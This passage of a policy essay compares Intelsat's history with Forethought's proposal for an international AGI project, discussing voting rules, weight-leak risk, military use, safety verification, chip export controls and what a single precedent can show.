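The safeguards could penalize the leader for breaking its promise while it still depended on the other founders, but none would reliably bind a country that had already gained an overwhelming advantage. Forethought's 2025 report leaves open whether enforcement is technically possible in that situation.

The draft treaty's deadline makes this worse, because the permanent terms could come as late as five years after AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar have a good reason for waiting, since people will design better institutions after more thought and with AGI to help them. But the partners would bear most of the risk of the delay. It would be safer to settle who controls the weights and data centers before the largest training run, while the partners can still withhold chips and money, and to leave the rest until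 later.

Intelsat's permanent voting formula, which based each member's votes on its use of the system, might not transfer either. MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix each country's votes in advance because AGI could make populations grow very quickly, perhaps by adding digital citizens, and a country could then gain votes by growing if votes depended on population. Similarly, if votes depended on AI use, a country could gain them by running more AI. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge, however, that fixed votes could become badly out of proportion over time.

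### Sharing without leaking

Intelsat's members could use many of the inventions that came out of its contracts, but an invention alone was not enough to build a satellite system. A French company that received an amplifier design still needed engineers and a factory to make the amplifier, and a rocket to put it into orbit. By contrast, someone who copies an AI model's weights gets the result of the whole training run and needs only enough computers to use it.

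One reader argued in an online discussion that a project with many members could not keep the technology from spreading, and that this might outweigh all its advantages. Defenders of the idea have answers besides keeping the membership small and dividing up the model weights. The project could require strict security from its contractors, and member governments could help protect developers in their countries. Countries with a share in the project would have less reason to train and publish their own models. Some spread might also be useful, because it would keep power from becoming too concentrated.

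The risk of a leak rises with the number of places that hold a usable copy of the AI. If each place independently has a 3% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak across nine places is 24%. Spreading the data centers across the founding countries protects the allies from the United States, but it also gives thieves more targets.

As a compromise, Forethought's 2025 report suggests giving a few founders full access to the technology and letting a larger group join later with less. Forethought thinks a project limited to the Five Eyes countries would have the fewest problems with trust. American rules on arms exports might also restrict what a larger group could receive. But including China and other competitors could reduce the risk of a race or a war.

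Under the 2026 design, countries outside the project could also get more limited access by paying to send requests to models running on the project's computers, without receiving the weights. This resembles leasing a satellite channel from Intelsat, and it should be much safer than handing over a copy of them.

The Europeans joined Intelsat partly to learn from American technology, so a country that received only profits and a few votes, with limited access to the technology, would have less reason to invest. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong reason to have few full partners, but it does not rule out a joint project. Private companies also have to protect their model weights, and Forethought thinks that government involvement could improve security over private development, even though additional partners could weaken it.

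### Military use

The American armed forces could leave Intelsat to its commercial business because they could build their own satellites. These carried military messages and did not take Intelsat's customers or weaken its position. Intelsat did miss out on some technical knowledge because of this separation. Forethought reports that American arms-export rules made it difficult for an international organization to learn from military systems.

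Military AGI would be harder to separate from civilian AGI. The same model could help a company plan its deliveries and an army plan an attack. Forethought lists intelligence analysis, strategic decisions, cyber operations, drone control and weapons research among the possible military uses. If each country's armed forces trained their own equally powerful model, the project would lose the monopoly that is supposed to let it slow down safely. If they could not train their own, the United States would have to let other governments vote on some of its most important military technology.

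Forethought hopes that AI could help by monitoring the project's models to make sure nobody uses them for military purposes. It also thinks countries would be more willing to share AGI if it favored defense over attack, or if strong defenses arrived first, though it does not claim that either is likely. Under the 2026 draft treaty, members would promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing, but the draft has no separate rules for military models.

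A project among close allies might still hold together. They already share intelligence and buy one another's weapons, and the American government might prefer joint control with them to a world in which several rivals had AGI. But Intelsat offers little evidence for this, because its members never had to share control of a military technology. The closest they came was an abandoned 1964 plan to share the satellites with the US military.

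### Safety rules

A communications satellite could fail or interfere with another satellite's signals, but it could not escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Intelsat therefore never needed rules for testing whether its technology was safe or for stopping work that had become too dangerous.

Some of Intelsat's voting rules would be unsuitable for a more dangerous technology. The 60-day rule made it easier to go ahead after a deadlock, which made sense when delay was the main danger. With a dangerous AI model, it would be safer if the rules made it easier to stop than to continue.

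Forethought's draft treaty covers safety. It requires extensive testing to reduce the risk that people lose control of the AI, and it bars models that could help anyone carry out a catastrophic attack. Members with two-thirds of the votes would also have to agree on a policy for developing more capable models responsibly. But the list of major decisions includes deploying a model, but not training one, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to continue a training run over every ally's objection unless the policy contained its own rule for halting it. The allies could refuse to deploy the finished model, but it would exist by then, and the commitment problem would apply to it.

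Agreements on weapons are better precedents for safety rules. The table gives four of the cases that Wasil and colleagues studied.

| Agreement | How others check compliance | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council | Iran began a secret program, which an opposition group exposed in 2002 |
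| New START | Each side could inspect the other's sites, and they exchanged data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | An international organization inspects sites and oversees the destruction of weapons | Syria used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret program until defectors exposed it |

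Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification. Inspections did not prevent every violation, but a large weapons program went undetected under a treaty that lacked them. Inspections can also reveal secrets, and the United States rejected one method of checking for biological weapons out of concern for proprietary information. AI companies and governments could raise the same objection to outsiders examining their models.

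A safety inspector for a joint AI project would have to work with a country or company that might want to conceal what it was doing. Intelsat did not have to solve this problem, because its members could see whether a satellite worked and had little reason to hide one. They also trusted Comsat's accounts and engineering enough to keep paying.

A joint project could still make AI development safer if it prevented a race. But MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that governments might handle the risk of AI escaping control less competently than companies would. Whether a project helped would depend on its ability to detect danger and stop, and Intelsat's history offers no evidence about either.

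### Would restrictions again provoke rivals?

MacAskill's design depends on keeping others from building AGI, at least for a short time. Under National Security Action Memorandum 338, the United States tried to protect Intelsat by controlling rocket launches, and this helped France persuade its neighbors to build Ariane. Controls on chips and training runs could have a similar effect, though they differ from launch controls in several ways.

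| | Rocket launches in the 1960s | Advanced chips | Large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse | The United States alone, among its allies | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers | Each government on its own territory |
| How easy evasion is | A launch is almost impossible to hide | Buyers can resell chips or rent them out remotely | Inspectors may not know what a data center is doing |
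| When control weakens | A rival builds its own rocket | A rival makes comparable chips | Better methods need less computing power |

The last problem could arise quickly. Suppose a model takes 4 × 10^27 operations to train, and researchers halve that number every year. After two years, someone could train an equivalent model with 10^27 operations, without exceeding the proposed threshold. The project could lower the threshold, but it would then have to monitor more companies and data centers.

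The suppliers would also have to keep agreeing. In its 2026 design, Forethought suggests that they might sell the most advanced chips only to the project, and refuse to supply countries that were not in good standing, which could include China and Russia. Such coordination can be difficult. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, makes decisions by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia undermined it by blocking updates to the control lists. A small group of chip suppliers could probably avoid that problem, but each would still lose sales.

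One reply is that MacAskill's design would give outsiders much more than the American policy of 1965 did. Countries that stayed below the threshold would receive part of the profits and could use the project's models, so they would have less reason to build their own. A rival might also be too late. Europe first flew Ariane more than six years after deciding to build it, and the project might need its monopoly for less time than that.

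This reply is fairly convincing for countries that would otherwise start from nothing. It is less convincing for China, which already has strong models and good reasons to build its own chips whatever the project does. Restrictions might slow China down, but they would also confirm that it could not depend on foreign suppliers.

Excluded countries might also react more violently than France did. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that countries afraid of a world government might steal the model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack data centers. They therefore want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises. But promises to outsiders have the same weakness as the promise to renegotiate, since both would have to hold after the project had become powerful enough to ignore them.

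### What can one successful case show?

Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept." Intelsat shows that the United States has been willing to share ownership of a strategically important technology it led, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such projects succeed.

People looking for an encouraging precedent are likely to choose a project they already know succeeded. Suppose governments had tried ten comparable projects. The chance of at least one success would be 89% if each project had a 20% chance of succeeding, and almost 100% if each had an 80% chance. A researcher would probably find a success in either case, so finding one is weak evidence of how likely such projects are to succeed.

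Inmarsat and Eutelsat provide less additional evidence for the Intelsat model than they might seem to, because both copied its design, used similar technology and began after it had already worked. The European Launcher Development Organisation is a less favourable comparison. Several of the same governments shared the cost and work of building a rocket, but they cancelled Europa II.

Internal documents from a single case can still be good evidence about causes. They show why the Europeans could insist on negotiating together and why they accepted interim terms, so someone designing an AI project can check whether the same conditions exist now. Estimating the AI project's chances of success would require studying a list of joint technology projects that includes the failures.
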